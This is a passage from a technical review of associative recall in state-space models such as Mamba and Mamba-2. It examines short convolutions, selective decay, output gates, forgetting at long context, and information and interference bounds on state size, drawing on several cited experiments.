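Decay is an unlikely explanation, since it should do less damage over short distances, but the models did just as badly at 64 tokens as at 256. Boesch and Wee think the models never learned which tokens to store. The only graded answer comes at the end of the sequence, after the filler has interfered with the pairs, so training gives the models almost no signal about what to keep.

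Models trained with varying distances between the pairs and the query solved the task in seven of ten runs. This probably works because short distances are easy and the model can extend what it learns from them to longer ones. These models read the sequence in both directions. A version that reads only forwards, as Mamba does, succeeded in five of ten runs with varied distances and extra graded answers.

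The training schedule mattered more at longer distances. In the version with decoy pairs that reuse the real keys, random distances failed in all nine runs at 256 tokens, while gradually raising the maximum distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs, but all six succeeded when the distance increased only while accuracy stayed above 60%. At either length, a researcher who tried only the schedule that failed could have mistaken a training problem for a limit of the architecture.

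The better schedule did not make up for a missing convolution. On the decoy task at 64 tokens, nine of ten runs succeeded with the convolution and none of ten succeeded without it. This is some of the best evidence that the convolution does more than compensate for careless training, though Boesch and Wee don't report tuning the learning rate for that comparison.

### What the convolution costs

A convolution gives each of its four positions a different weight, so B 3 and 3 B produce different mixtures. Recall depends on this difference, because the model has to distinguish which token came first. But sensitivity to order can be a disadvantage when order shouldn't matter.

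*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* tests this with small arithmetic problems. The model sees a number followed by two of four symbols, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Symbol 3 subtracts 2 and symbol 4 subtracts 8, so applying both would subtract 10, but in the training data the pair 3 4 subtracts 6, and the pair 4 3 never appears. Given 50 followed by 4 3, a model that applies the symbols one after the other outputs 40, and a model that treats the pair like 3 4 outputs 44.

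Mamba strongly preferred the step-by-step answer. When the researchers changed the task so that Mamba could get 4 3 right only by treating it the same as 3 4, it learned 3 4 perfectly but still failed on 4 3. Setting all the convolution's weights to 1 makes the two orders produce the same mixture. With this change, Mamba favoured the symmetrical answer on the original task. Adding a convolution to a Transformer made it favour the step-by-step answer, as the unmodified Mamba did.

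Two interventions confirmed that the answers depended mainly on the convolution. Blocking the recurrence from carrying the number and the symbols to later positions barely changed the answers. Replacing the convolution's output with its output from a sequence containing 4 3 changed nearly all the answers to the answer for 4 3. The number and its symbols are adjacent, as keys and values are in MQAR, so these models could answer with little use of the recurrence.

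In a second task, the model reads five orderings of the same three numbers, then one of them in reverse, and must identify which one was reversed. Filler before the reversed sequence stops the convolution from reaching back to the originals. Mamba learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than guessing on new ones, while a Transformer solved the task. Mamba solved it once the researchers added position embeddings and a path around the convolution. They made both changes at once and acknowledge that the position embeddings contributed, so this result doesn't isolate the convolution's effect.

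The failures also occurred in small models trained, by default, with a single learning-rate schedule that peaks at 0.00025. The researchers varied the depth and the scale of the starting weights, but Okpekpe and Orvieto's results suggest that a wider search over learning rates could change the outcome. The experiment with equal weights is more convincing because it changes the suspected cause directly, and the model's preference changes with it.

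### What a failed run can show

One successful run shows that an architecture can represent a solution to the task it was tested on, but no number of failed runs can show that it can't without an accompanying proof. Such a proof exists for Koren and colleagues' simplified layer, but none is available for a complete Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98% result is a counterexample to the claim that a complete Mamba always needs a convolution.

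Failed runs usually give only a rough estimate of how often a particular training recipe works. If five runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After ten failures, it could be as high as 26%. This uncertainty matters when each run either succeeds or fails completely, as in the distractor task. A failure is more informative when the researchers have searched a fine grid of learning rates and found that the best value isn't at the edge, trained until the scores stopped improving, and shown that a similar model succeeds with the same recipe.

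By that standard, there is good evidence that the convolution makes recall easier to learn. It helped in every recurrent model Boesch and Wee tested, and it still helped the delta-rule model after tuning. Ease of learning matters in practice because nobody tunes a language model's training for one recall task.

Success without a convolution also doesn't change what Arora and colleagues found inside models that have one. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not trace how their one-layer Mamba binds its pairs without a convolution. Interchange interventions on that model could show whether it uses token-dependent decay or something else.

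## What do selectivity and the output gate add?

The short convolution can bring a key and its value to the same position, but the rest of the block still has to store the pair, keep it until the query and pick it out from the others. Papers often call all of this "gating", but the word covers three separate mechanisms that act on different parts of the state. The state is a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each slot.

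| Mechanism | What the current token sets | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token-dependent decay ($\Delta$) | One step size per channel | Preserve or shrink a row of the state, and scale the new write to that row |
| Token-dependent writing and reading ($B$ and $C$) | One number per slot, shared by all channels | Choose which columns to write to and read from |
| Output gate | One number per channel | Pass or block a row's readout, without changing the state |

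Selectivity here refers to the first two rows of the table. Gu and Dao don't call it "gating" because that word is now used so loosely. For example, multiplying a token's vector by a function of itself counts as gating, although this is little more than an activation function and involves no other token.

### Selective copying with fixed and selective recurrences

To compare selectivity with the output gate, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models of width 64 on selective copying for 400,000 steps. They varied the type of block and the component inside it that carries information along the sequence:

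| Block | Fixed recurrence (S4) | Fixed long filter (Hyena) | Selective recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output gate | 18.3% | – | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

A random guess among the 15 non-blank tokens would be right 6.7% of the time. Selectivity raised the ungated model's accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%, while moving the fixed recurrence into a gated block raised it only to about 57%. Some of that smaller gain may come from the short convolution in the H3 and Mamba blocks rather than from the gate.

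The gate helps so little because the difficulty comes from the irregular spacing of the tokens. Blocking the output at a blank doesn't bring the tokens on either side of it closer together. Gu and Dao point out that if the blank's vector is all zeros, the input is already masked, yet the task is still hard.

The comparison separates selectivity from the type of block, but it doesn't separate $\Delta$ from $B$ and $C$, because the selective recurrence makes all three depend on the token. A good reason to credit $\Delta$ is that setting $\Delta_t$ to zero at a blank stops both the write to the state and the decay of what is already stored. Setting $B_t$ to zero stops only the write, so the stored content keeps decaying at the usual rate and the irregular spacing still affects the result.

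### Switching the settings separately

Gu and Dao did vary the three settings separately in language models with about 350 million parameters:

| Settings that depend on the token | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| $B$ | 10.15 |
| $C$ | 9.98 |
| $\Delta$ | 9.81 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 9.12 |
| $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ | 8.71 |

Their conclusion that $\Delta$ is the most important setting holds if only one setting can depend on the token. But letting both $B$ and $C$ depend on the token lowered perplexity by 1.81, compared with 1.12 for $\Delta$ alone.

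The settings partly do the same job, since their three separate gains add up to 2.85, more than the 2.22 that the model gained from all three together. This conflicts with the paper's description of them as working in synergy. The exception is $B$ and $C$, whose joint gain slightly exceeds 1.73, the sum of their separate gains. This is what one would expect if the model uses them for lookup, because storing a value under a key is of little use unless the model can later read from the same place.

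Making $B$ and $C$ selective also made a larger state more useful. Increasing $N$ from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 when $B$ and $C$ depended on the token, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 when they were fixed. With a fixed $B$, every slot in a channel receives the same inputs in the same proportions. The slots differ only in how fast they decay, so the model can't put different tokens in different slots.

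### Looking up a key by channel or by slot

The output gate can help more with MQAR than with selective copying. Huang and colleagues proved that one layer with a fixed recurrence can solve MQAR if it has a gate, and that one Mamba or Mamba-2 layer can solve it without a gate. Their version of the task has $K$ key-value pairs, exactly $K$ possible keys, and a value vocabulary of size $V$.

The fixed layer gives each key its own group of channels, with one channel in the group for each possible value. For the table A 6 B 3 C 7 with only three possible values, this takes nine channels. The layer then works as follows:

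1. **Embed.** A key's vector has a large number in every channel of its own group. A value's vector has a 1 in its own place in every group.
2. **Bind.** The convolution adds the previous token's vector, with a high weight, to the current one. A threshold then removes everything except the channel that belongs to both the previous key and the current value. When 6 follows A, only the channel for 6 in A's group stays active.
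3. **Store.** The recurrence adds up these vectors without any decay.
4. **Look up.** At the query B, the output gate opens B's group of channels and closes the others.

After the table, the nine channels contain:

| Group | Value 3 | Value 6 | Value 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gate leaves only the middle row, so the layer outputs 3. The recurrence doesn't have to depend on the token, because the convolution has already determined where each value goes. A sum without decay loses the order and spacing of the pairs. This doesn't matter for MQAR with unique keys, but the same method wouldn't solve selective copying, which requires the order.

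The Mamba construction instead gives each key its own column. $B_t$ selects the column where a value is stored, and $C_t$ selects the column to read. Mamba computes $x$, $B$ and $C$ from the same convolution, so $C_t$ also depends on the token before the query. The construction gives the current token a larger weight so that the query has the larger effect on $C_t$.

Mamba-2's separate convolutions avoid this mixing, which lets Huang and colleagues compress the keys as well as the values. Up to constant factors, the constructions need these sizes:

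| Layer | Uses the output gate | Width $D$ | State dimension $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recurrence | Yes | $K \log V$ | 1 |
| Mamba | No | $K + \log V$ | $K$ |
| Mamba-2 | No | $\log K + \log V$ | $\log K$ |

The Mamba-2 sizes can't be right for very large tables. Koren and colleagues' lower bound requires the state size to grow at least in proportion to $K \log V$ at fixed precision, which eventually exceeds what the construction provides. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction can fail when most keys share one value, but the lower bound also covers values drawn at random.

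None of the three constructions uses token-dependent decay. They show what the gate or $B$ and $C$ can contribute to lookup, but $\Delta$ has no role in them because they keep everything they store. This fits Boesch and Wee's finding that decay made no clear difference to the delta-rule model's recall of 32 pairs.

### Training at the predicted sizes

Huang and colleagues then trained one-layer models of many widths on tables of 4 to 32 pairs, with 128 possible values and sequences of 100 tokens. They disabled the output gate in Mamba and Mamba-2, kept it in the model with the fixed recurrence, and took the best of seven runs at each size.

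The predicted widths were reasonably good at separating the models that reached 100% accuracy from those that did not. The fixed recurrence needed the widest models and Mamba-2 the narrowest. Changing $N$ hardly affected the fixed recurrence, as the theory predicts, while Mamba never reached 100% accuracy with $N$ below $K$.

These tables were small enough for Mamba-2 to avoid the problem at its predicted sizes. Thirty-two values drawn from 128 possibilities carry 224 bits of information. A Mamba-2 with a width of 8 and the $N$ of about 28 used for 32 pairs has over 200 numbers in its state, more than enough to hold that information.

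The result for Mamba's $N$ is harder to interpret because $K$ is both the number of pairs and the number of possible keys in this task. A model doesn't always need a separate slot for every possible key, since Koren and colleagues' layer with $N = 32$ handled 512 possible keys. The theorems also show only that certain sizes are enough, so a smaller model could solve the task in a way that training didn't find. With 512 possible values, training didn't find good solutions for the fixed recurrence at any width tried.

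The agreement on size is also weak evidence about the mechanism. Huang and colleagues describe their constructions as possible solutions and did not test whether the trained models use them. The linear layers that Koren and colleagues decoded did not store each pair in its own column.

### How $\Delta$ keeps a token

To study the role of $\Delta$, Huang and colleagues calculated how much a small change to the input at position $j$ alters a slot of the state at a later position $t$:

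$$\left|\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_j}\right| = c_j \exp\left(-|A| \sum_{r=j+1}^{t} \Delta_r\right)$$

The factor $c_j$ depends on the input up to position $j$ but not on how much text follows. In a fixed recurrence, the step size $\Delta$ is the same at every token, so an input's influence falls exponentially with distance, whereas in Mamba it falls exponentially with the sum of the step sizes at later tokens.

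If $|A|\sum\Delta$ never exceeds a constant $c$, a token's influence never falls below $e^{-c}$ times its original size, however long the sequence. A fixed recurrence can also retain a token for a long time by making $|A|$ tiny, but then it retains every other token too. Mamba can use a large $\Delta$ until it has read the token it needs and a $\Delta$ near zero afterwards.

This works well for a single token. With a table of pairs, the layer has to write new pairs to the same rows without losing the old ones. A small $\Delta$ preserves the old pairs but also weakens the new writes, so the layer has to compensate with a larger $B_t$.

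A model can recall a token only if the token still influences the state, but that influence isn't enough. The state may still depend on the token after interference has made the token impossible to identify.

### Keeping the fifth token

Huang and colleagues tested this use of $\Delta$ with a task in which the model reads random tokens and must output the fifth one at every later position. They removed the convolution and the output gate to test the recurrence alone. The sequences had 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, and each result is an average over three runs:

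| One-layer model | Accuracy without position information | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recurrence (S4D) | 9% | 8% |
| Mamba recurrence | 8% | 100% |

A random token carries no information about its position, so a Mamba recurrence that computes $\Delta_t$ from the token alone can't pick out the fifth one to store. It can if the input also includes the position. In the one-slot case described at the start, the gate $g_t$ sets how much of the state the new token replaces. If $g_t$ is 1 up to position 5 and 0 afterwards, each of the first five tokens overwrites the state, which then keeps the fifth. A fixed recurrence can't change its gate this way, even when the input includes the position. S4D with positions and the same width and $N$ still scored 94% at a length of only 10 tokens, so its failure depends on how many tokens it has to ignore.

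The decay factors that Mamba learned match this rule. They were mostly close to 0 before the fifth token and mostly close to 1 from then on. When Huang and colleagues lengthened the sequences, a larger share of the factors were close to 1. S4D, by contrast, had to retain or forget all tokens at the same rate.

Mamba's success also depended on size. The model with 100% accuracy had a width of 32 and $N = 8$, while one with a width of 8 and $N = 32$ scored only 28%, although their states hold the same number of values. A deeper model might not need explicit positions, because a layer without decay can count tokens by adding 1 at each step.

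The task is one case of a broader theorem about functions with sudden jumps. Given positions, Mamba's recurrence can approximate Haar wavelets, which are short functions shaped like a step up and a step down. For a function with $m$ jumps that is constant between them, $N$ components can reduce the error to the order of $2^{-N/3m}$. S4D's components are more like smooth waves, and the error they can achieve shrinks only like $1/N$.

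### When a new value must replace an old one

In basic MQAR, each key has one value, so the model never has to erase anything. Huang and colleagues' version of the induction-heads task does require erasing, because any token can repeat and the model must output whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Gu and Dao's version has a single fixed trigger instead.

For example, in the sequence B A C B D C B, the correct output at the last B is D, because D followed B most recently. A state that only adds pairs has both A and D stored under B and returns them with equal weight. To answer correctly, the layer has to remove or weaken the A stored under B when D arrives, without losing what it has stored under A and C.

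When a key appeared more than once, Koren and colleagues' one-layer linear models could only guess among its values. Those models have no decay, so their failure doesn't show whether a complete one-layer Mamba would also fail.

Ordinary decay can help when a key's value is replaced, because it leaves the newer value stronger than the older one. Suppose every slot keeps 97% of its content at each token. A value written ten tokens before its replacement has 74% of the replacement's strength, so the newer value dominates. But a pair that appeared 60 tokens ago and was never replaced has faded to 16%. If its key overlaps by 0.2 with the key of a pair the model has just read, interference from the new pair is stronger than the correct value.

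### A step size for every slot

A more precise solution is to erase only what the layer has stored under the repeated key. If each key has its own column, this means erasing only that column. Mamba's $\Delta$ isn't suited to this because it has one value per channel, and a large value erases that channel's entire row, including what is stored there for other keys.

Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, Mamba-$\Delta^\top$, that has one step size per slot instead. For channel $d$ and slot $n$, with $A = -1$, the update is

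$$h_t[d,n] = e^{-\Delta_t[n]}\,h_{t-1}[d,n] + x_t[d]\,B_t[n]$$

When D follows the second B, the layer makes $\Delta_t$ very large in B's column and keeps it near zero in the others. This erases A and stores D in its place. The update also no longer multiplies the write by $\Delta_t$, so erasing a column doesn't inflate the new value. Huang and colleagues proved that one such layer solves the task with $D = 2V$ and $N = V$, whatever the length of the sequence. (The proof treats $\Delta$ as zero in the other columns. The softplus function that computes it gives 0.69 for an input of zero, so the layer also needs a negative bias.)

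The test of the variant used 100-token sequences designed to require both replacing old pairs and remembering pairs for a long time. In three quarters of the sequences, one special token appeared only twice, near the start and near the end, 80 to 98 positions apart. The layer had to remember what followed its first appearance while other tokens kept repeating with new successors. Without such sequences, a standard Mamba can do well on small vocabularies by letting old pairs fade, since most tokens soon reappear.

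In the best of five runs, Mamba-$\Delta^\top$ matched or outperformed standard Mamba at every size tested. It reached 100% only at or above the width that the proof requires. This suggests that the direction in which $\Delta$ varies matters for replacing old values.

But the comparison may put standard Mamba at a disadvantage, because both models ran with their output gate disabled. With a gate, a layer can give each key its own group of channels, as in the MQAR construction for a fixed recurrence. A separate step size for each channel could then erase one group without changing the others. This would require a wide model, but standard Mamba might then solve the task without a change to its recurrence.

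The variant also depends on each key having its own slot. If keys are spread over many slots, as in the layers that Koren and colleagues decoded, wiping one slot damages several pairs. The delta rule avoids this because it subtracts the value stored under a particular key vector, even when that vector spans many slots.

### Models that don't learn to forget

A model can have a mechanism for forgetting without learning to use it during training. *Stuffed Mamba* examines this in Mamba-2 models pretrained on text with a context of about 8,000 tokens. Within that length, all but the smallest model retrieved a five-digit number hidden in the text almost perfectly. Beyond 16,000 tokens, retrieval was poor or failed completely.

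The models failed even when the number was close to the end. If they had only forgotten old tokens, recent ones should still have been easy to recall. The researchers concluded that the models were retaining too much old material, which interfered with the new.

The decay values support this. In one layer, three of the first eight heads retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, so $|A|\Delta$ averaged less than about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ per token.

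The researchers also made pretrained models forget more, without retraining them. One method multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and every $B_t$ by 0.75. The change to the decay looks negligible, but it reduces a token's contribution to 44% after 8,000 tokens and to 4% after 32,000. The other method subtracted the contribution of everything before a recent window, which is possible because the state is a weighted sum:

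$$h_t^{\text{window}} = h_t - (\alpha_{t-r+1} \cdots \alpha_t)\,h_{t-r}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the decay factor at each token and $r$ is the length of the window. Both methods reduced the rise in error on long texts, although the first made predictions worse on short ones. Since the window removes only old material, its success is good evidence that the old material was causing the rise in error.

Interference between stored tokens may not be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers gave a model only line breaks, the mean and variance of the state in some heads still changed sharply beyond the training length, mostly because of a few extreme channels. A text of line breaks has almost no distinct information that could interfere. The state may also be reaching values that the later layers never received in training, and forcing the model to forget would help with that too.

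Training seems to cause the excessive retention. The researchers trained a Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens and tested it at intervals. Early versions could retrieve numbers from contexts longer than 512 tokens. With more training, retrieval improved within 512 tokens and got worse beyond it. Forgetting did not help the model during training, because 512 tokens did not overload its state.

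If this explanation is right, models with larger states should need longer training sequences to learn to forget. The researchers found that the minimum training length grew in proportion to state size. They counted a model as having learned to forget if, over a million tokens, its error stayed below twice the maximum it reached within the training length. This test measures stability, and the researchers inferred forgetting from it.

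Toy models trained on basic MQAR benefit even less from learning to forget, because the sequences are short and each key keeps the same value. Their decay settings are therefore weak evidence of what Mamba would learn from a task with repeated keys or much longer sequences.

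## How much state does recall need?

Forgetting frees space in the state, but a model that may be queried about any pair in the table has to hold all $K$ pairs at once. The state must therefore be at least large enough to store the information in the table. In practice, interference causes errors long before that information fills the state.

### The information bound

Koren and colleagues' version of MQAR draws values from half the vocabulary, so a random value carries $\log_2(V/2)$ bits and $K$ random values carry $K\log_2(V/2)$ bits. With $V = 1{,}024$, that is 9 bits per value and 144 bits for 16 pairs.

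The state has to contain nearly all of this information by the end of the table. To see why, suppose someone copies the state at that point and runs the model from it $K$ times, each time with a different key as the query. If the answers are right, they reveal every value, so the values must have been in the state. For a state of $S$ numbers with $b$ bits each, and a model that answers correctly with probability $1 - \delta$, this gives

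$$bS \ge (1-\delta)\,K \log_2(V/2) - 1$$

At fixed precision, the state must grow at least in proportion to $K$. The proof does not depend on how the model updates its state, so it also applies to a full Mamba with decay and an output gate.

Copying has a similar bound, but accuracy falls faster when the state is too small. The Kempner Institute researchers proved that a model whose state has $M$ possible configurations copies a random string of $L$ tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of size $V$, perfectly with probability below $M/V^L$. Each missing bit therefore halves the best possible score, and a model whose state is ten bits short succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. In recall, a model with room for half the table can still answer about half the queries. The copying bound holds regardless of the number of weights or the computation per token, so a bigger network with the same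 state would still be subject to it.

Neither bound comes close to explaining why toy models fail. A Mamba layer with $D = 64$ and $N = 16$ has 128 channels and a state of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers could hold 32,768 bits, over 200 times what 16 pairs require. Storing a value for each of the 512 possible keys would take about a seventh of the state's capacity.

### Trading memory for recall

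A bigger state improves recall in practice. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, who designed MQAR, compared a broad set of architectures in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) and identified a trade-off between state size and recall. They built a model called Based, whose state size can be adjusted to move along this trade-off. The full version combines linear attention with sliding-window attention, which is ordinary attention restricted to the most recent tokens.

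Based has two settings that change the size of its memory: the length of the window and the number of features in the linear attention's keys. For keys and values of width 64, a window of 64 tokens stores 8,192 numbers, and so does linear attention with 128 features. The window stores recent tokens separately, so they do not interfere, but it loses everything older. Linear attention can reach back any distance, but its key-value pairs share one state and can interfere with one another. By enlarging the memory, the researchers could recover the full quality of attention, but they lost the small state that makes recurrent models attractive.

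### The state can hold an answer that the model misreads

The earlier two-dimensional example compressed the keys but kept the values one-hot, and the model still ranked the right value first. It fails once the values are compressed as well. Keep the keys A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), and let the values be 6 = (1, 0), 3 = (0, 1) and 7 = (0.6, 0.8). The table A 6 B 3 C 7 then gives the state

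$$h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the query B, the readout is $(1.08, 1.64)$. The model compares this with each value's vector and picks the highest score:

| Query | Score for 6 | Score for 3 | Score for 7 | Answer | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 1.08 | 1.64 | 1.96 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.64 | 7 | 7 |

The value 7 scores highest on every query because its vector lies between the other two and overlaps with both. The layer gets one query in three right, no better than guessing among the values in the table.

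Yet the state still contains the whole table. The state's first column is A's value plus 0.6 times B's value. The nine possible combinations of those two values all give different columns, so anyone who knows the keys can work out both values from the first column and then find C's value from the second. The layer fails because it can only take dot products, which don't separate the pairs. The information bound assumes the best possible decoder, which Mamba does not have.

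### A law for interference

Koren and colleagues calculated how often this kind of interference produces a wrong answer in a one-layer linear Mamba that uses the convolution-and-lookup circuit. Their result for the probability of correct recall is

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aK+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It is 50% at $z = 0$ and about 98% at $z = 2$.

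The first square root compares the right value's score with the noise around it. The calculation treats the compressed tokens as random directions. Two random unit vectors in $D$ dimensions have an average overlap of 0 with a variance of $1/D$, so this is the variance for values, while the variance for keys is $1/N$. The scores then have three ingredients:

- The matching pair adds 1 to the score of the right value.
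- Each other pair adds a key overlap multiplied by a value overlap, with a variance of $1/(ND)$. For $K$ pairs, this comes to $K/(ND)$.
- The matching pair also leaks into the scores of wrong values that resemble the right one, which adds a variance of $1/D$.

The total variance is $(K+N)/(ND)$. Dividing the signal of 1 by the square root of this variance gives the first term of the law when $a = 1$.

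The second square root comes from the number of competing values. The right value's score has to exceed the highest of about $V$ noisy scores, and the highest of $V$ standard normal variables is typically near $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$.

The constant $a$ adjusts for how many stored pairs interfere. With random token vectors, $a = 2$ on single-query recall, because the accidental pairs between one value and the next key interfere as much as the real ones. Trained layers filter out the accidental pairs, which brings $a$ down to 1. In MQAR, the random tokens between queries add false pairs that the layer can't filter. They raise the number of interfering pairs from $K$ to $1.5K$ by the end of the sequence, so the average is $1.25K$ and $a$ is about 5/4.

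For $V = 1{,}024$, $N = 16$, $D = 64$ and $a = 1$, the second term is 3.72. With 16 pairs, the first term is $\sqrt{1{,}024/32} = 5.66$, and $\Phi(1.93)$ gives 97% recall. With 64 pairs, the first term falls to $\sqrt{1{,}024/80} = 3.58$, and recall falls to 44%. The layer would therefore get more than half its answers wrong, even though the table of 64 values needs only 576 bits, less than 2% of the layer's 32,768.

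At the same size, the law gives these predictions for other values of $a$:

| Model and task | $a$ | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with random token vectors, MQAR | 3 | 61% | 24% | 7% |
| Trained linear layer, single-query AR | 1 | 97% | 81% | 44% |
| Trained linear layer, MQAR | 5/4 | 95% | 71% | 32% |
| Trained full Mamba, MQAR | 5/8 | 99% | 95% | 71% |

Vocabulary size affects recall much less than the number of pairs. Recall falls from 97% to 84% when $V$ rises from 1,024 to 50,000, but to 44% when the number of pairs quadruples. Doubling the width also helps more than doubling $N$, even though both double the state. With 64 pairs, doubling the width would raise recall from 44% to 91%, while doubling $N$ would raise it only to 81%, because a larger $N$ doesn't reduce the leak between similar values.

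For large tables, the law requires $ND$ to grow in proportion to $K \ln V$, the same rate as the information bound, but the constants are very different. To reach 50% recall with $V = 1{,}024$, a layer needs about 28 state numbers per pair. At 16 bits each, those numbers use 444 bits to store a 9-bit value.

Guaranteeing perfect recall would require a far larger state. Koren and colleagues also derived a condition for this guarantee, which assumes that all the overlaps add up in the worst way. For 16 pairs and $V = 1{,}024$, with equal overlaps for keys and values, the condition requires $D$ and $N$ of about 2,900 each. The law requires only 64 and 16 because it accounts for positive and negative overlaps canceling and allows occasional mistakes.

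### Where the approximations break down

The 44% prediction is less precise than it looks. For a vocabulary of 1,024, $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ overstates how high the best competitor is likely to score. The next correction in the paper's proof lowers this estimate from 3.72 to 3.12, which would raise predicted recall with 64 pairs from 44% to 68%. The simpler expression still fits the trained models closely, so other errors in the theory probably compensate for this one.

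The law also fails for very narrow layers. With $D = 8$ and $V = 1{,}024$, it predicts recall below 20% however large $N$ is. But if $N$ is large enough to give every key its own slot, nothing interferes and the readout is exactly the stored value. A unit vector overlaps more with itself than with any other unit vector, so the layer would always answer correctly. The normal distribution allows overlaps greater than 1, which unit vectors can't have, and in eight dimensions this error dominates the prediction.

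### How well trained models fit

To test the law, Koren and colleagues trained one-layer models at hundreds of combinations of $D$ and $N$. They plotted accuracy against the law's first term, and the results for the linear layers fell close to the predicted curve on both single-query recall and MQAR. Wide layers with a small $N$ lay on the same curve as narrower layers with a larger $N$.

For the full Mamba, $a$ was halved from 5/4 to 5/8 to fit the results, not because the theory gives that value. The nonlinearities, decay or output gate may reduce interference, but the training also differed. The full models trained for up to 20,000 steps and the linear ones for up to 2,000, and the results are the best of five runs for the full models and the best of three for the linear ones.

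Scoring only the best run would be misleading if success at a given size were a rare accident. The researchers show all five runs separately for one grid of full models. The boundary between sizes that worked and sizes that failed was consistent across runs, which differed mainly in isolated failures.

The law fit less well in a larger test, with $D = 150$, $N = 75$, vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 and between 250 and 1,000 pairs. Accuracy fell as the vocabulary grew, but the drop was 1.18 to 1.56 times as steep as predicted, measured on the scale of $\Phi$'s argument. For a layer with 95% recall at $V = 1{,}000$, the law predicts about 76% at $V = 50{,}000$, while the steepest measured rate would put recall below 60%. The researchers attribute the difference to the approximations in the law. A state size chosen with the law for a realistic vocabulary should include a wide margin.

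### More layers and more heads

Adding layers increases the total state, and in the theory $\Lambda$ layers with state dimension $N$ recall as well as one layer with state dimension $\Lambda N$. The residual connections pass the original tokens up the stack, so each layer can perform the whole lookup itself. It compresses the keys in its own way, stores the key-value pairs and adds its answer to a running total. The layers' contributions to the correct value add up, while the errors from their different key compressions partly cancel.

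The experiments on linear models also show that adding layers does not reduce the total state needed for recall when each key has a single value, unlike in the earlier test with repeated keys. Models with one layer and $N = 12$, two layers and $N = 6$, three layers and $N = 4$, and four layers and $N = 3$ all reached about 38% accuracy on MQAR.

Heads are more complicated because Mamba-2 can share different parts of the computation between them. In the standard design, all heads use the same $B$ and $C$, and each stores its own share of the channels. Koren and colleagues prove that simplified Mamba-2 layers of this kind recall exactly as well as a layer with a single head. Two other designs feed the same $x$ to all $M$ heads, which leaves only $D/M$ channels for the values and makes recall worse. Both designs also gave worse perplexity in Dao and Gu's full Mamba-2 language models.

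Recall improved only when every head had its own $B$ and $C$. According to the proof, the gain can be as large as that from making the state dimension $M$ times larger. To reach this limit, however, the proof assumes that every head stores the whole value vector, while in the model as defined each head stores only its share. The model's total state is still $D \times N$ numbers, as in the standard design, so the improvement in the experiments seems to come from using the same memory better, though this requires more weights.

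### Can the state grow more slowly than the table?

In Huang and colleagues' construction for Mamba-2, $N$ and $D$ grow only logarithmically with $K$, which conflicts with the information bound at fixed precision.

Higher precision doesn't resolve the conflict for this construction. The bound counts bits, and a single number with enough digits could in principle encode an entire table. But each entry of this construction's state is a sum of $K$ terms, all equal to plus or minus the same amount. The sum can take only $K + 1$ different values, so it carries at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits even in perfect arithmetic. The information in the whole state therefore grows like a power of $\log K$, and a large enough table exceeds it.

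The problem is that the proof fixes $\varepsilon$, the largest overlap allowed between two compressed keys, and treats the combined interference from the other pairs as small. But there are $K - 1$ other pairs, and if they all have the same value, that value's score can reach $\varepsilon(K-1)$. For this case, Huang and colleagues suggest reducing $\varepsilon$, which they expect to preserve the logarithmic growth.

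That is true of a single reduction, but $\varepsilon$ must shrink as the table grows, and the required number of dimensions is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. When the other keys share a value, keeping the leak below 1 requires $\varepsilon < 1/(K-1)$, so the guaranteed $N$ grows like $K^2 \log K$. Random values are easier because their leaks partly cancel, but under the scaling law, $N$ still grows in proportion to $K$ for large tables at a fixed width and vocabulary.

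In an appendix, Koren and colleagues compare their bounds only with this earlier work's construction for the original Mamba, which gives every key its own slot. They say their layer can be smaller because it compresses the keys as well as the values. This doesn't explain the disagreement about Mamba-2, whose construction also compresses both. The two circuits are nearly the same, and the estimates differ because only the scaling law accounts for the noise as pairs accumulate.

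Huang and colleagues' experiments, with at most 32 keys, were too small to reveal the problem. Their main comparison set $N = 8 \ln K$, which gives about 11, 17 and 22 for 4, 8 and 16 keys. In these three cases the models had a slot for every key, so they did not need to compress the keys. At these sizes, a logarithmic requirement is also hard to tell apart from a linear one with a small constant.

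The bit count rules out these sizes only for much larger tables. Suppose $N = 8 \ln K$ and $D = \ln K + \ln V$, so that $D$ is about 8 for 32 keys and 128 possible values. With 16-bit numbers, the state has too few bits for tables of more than about 1,700 pairs. With 32-bit numbers, the limit is about 4,000. Interference should cause errors well before that, but the scaling law is too unreliable for layers this narrow to predict exactly when. Training the same models on a few hundred pairs, with $N$ still set to $8 \ln K$, would test this directly.

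### Capacity and use

These calculations estimate how much a state can hold, but a trained model may hold much less. The Kempner Institute researchers point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but that a model may not learn to do this.

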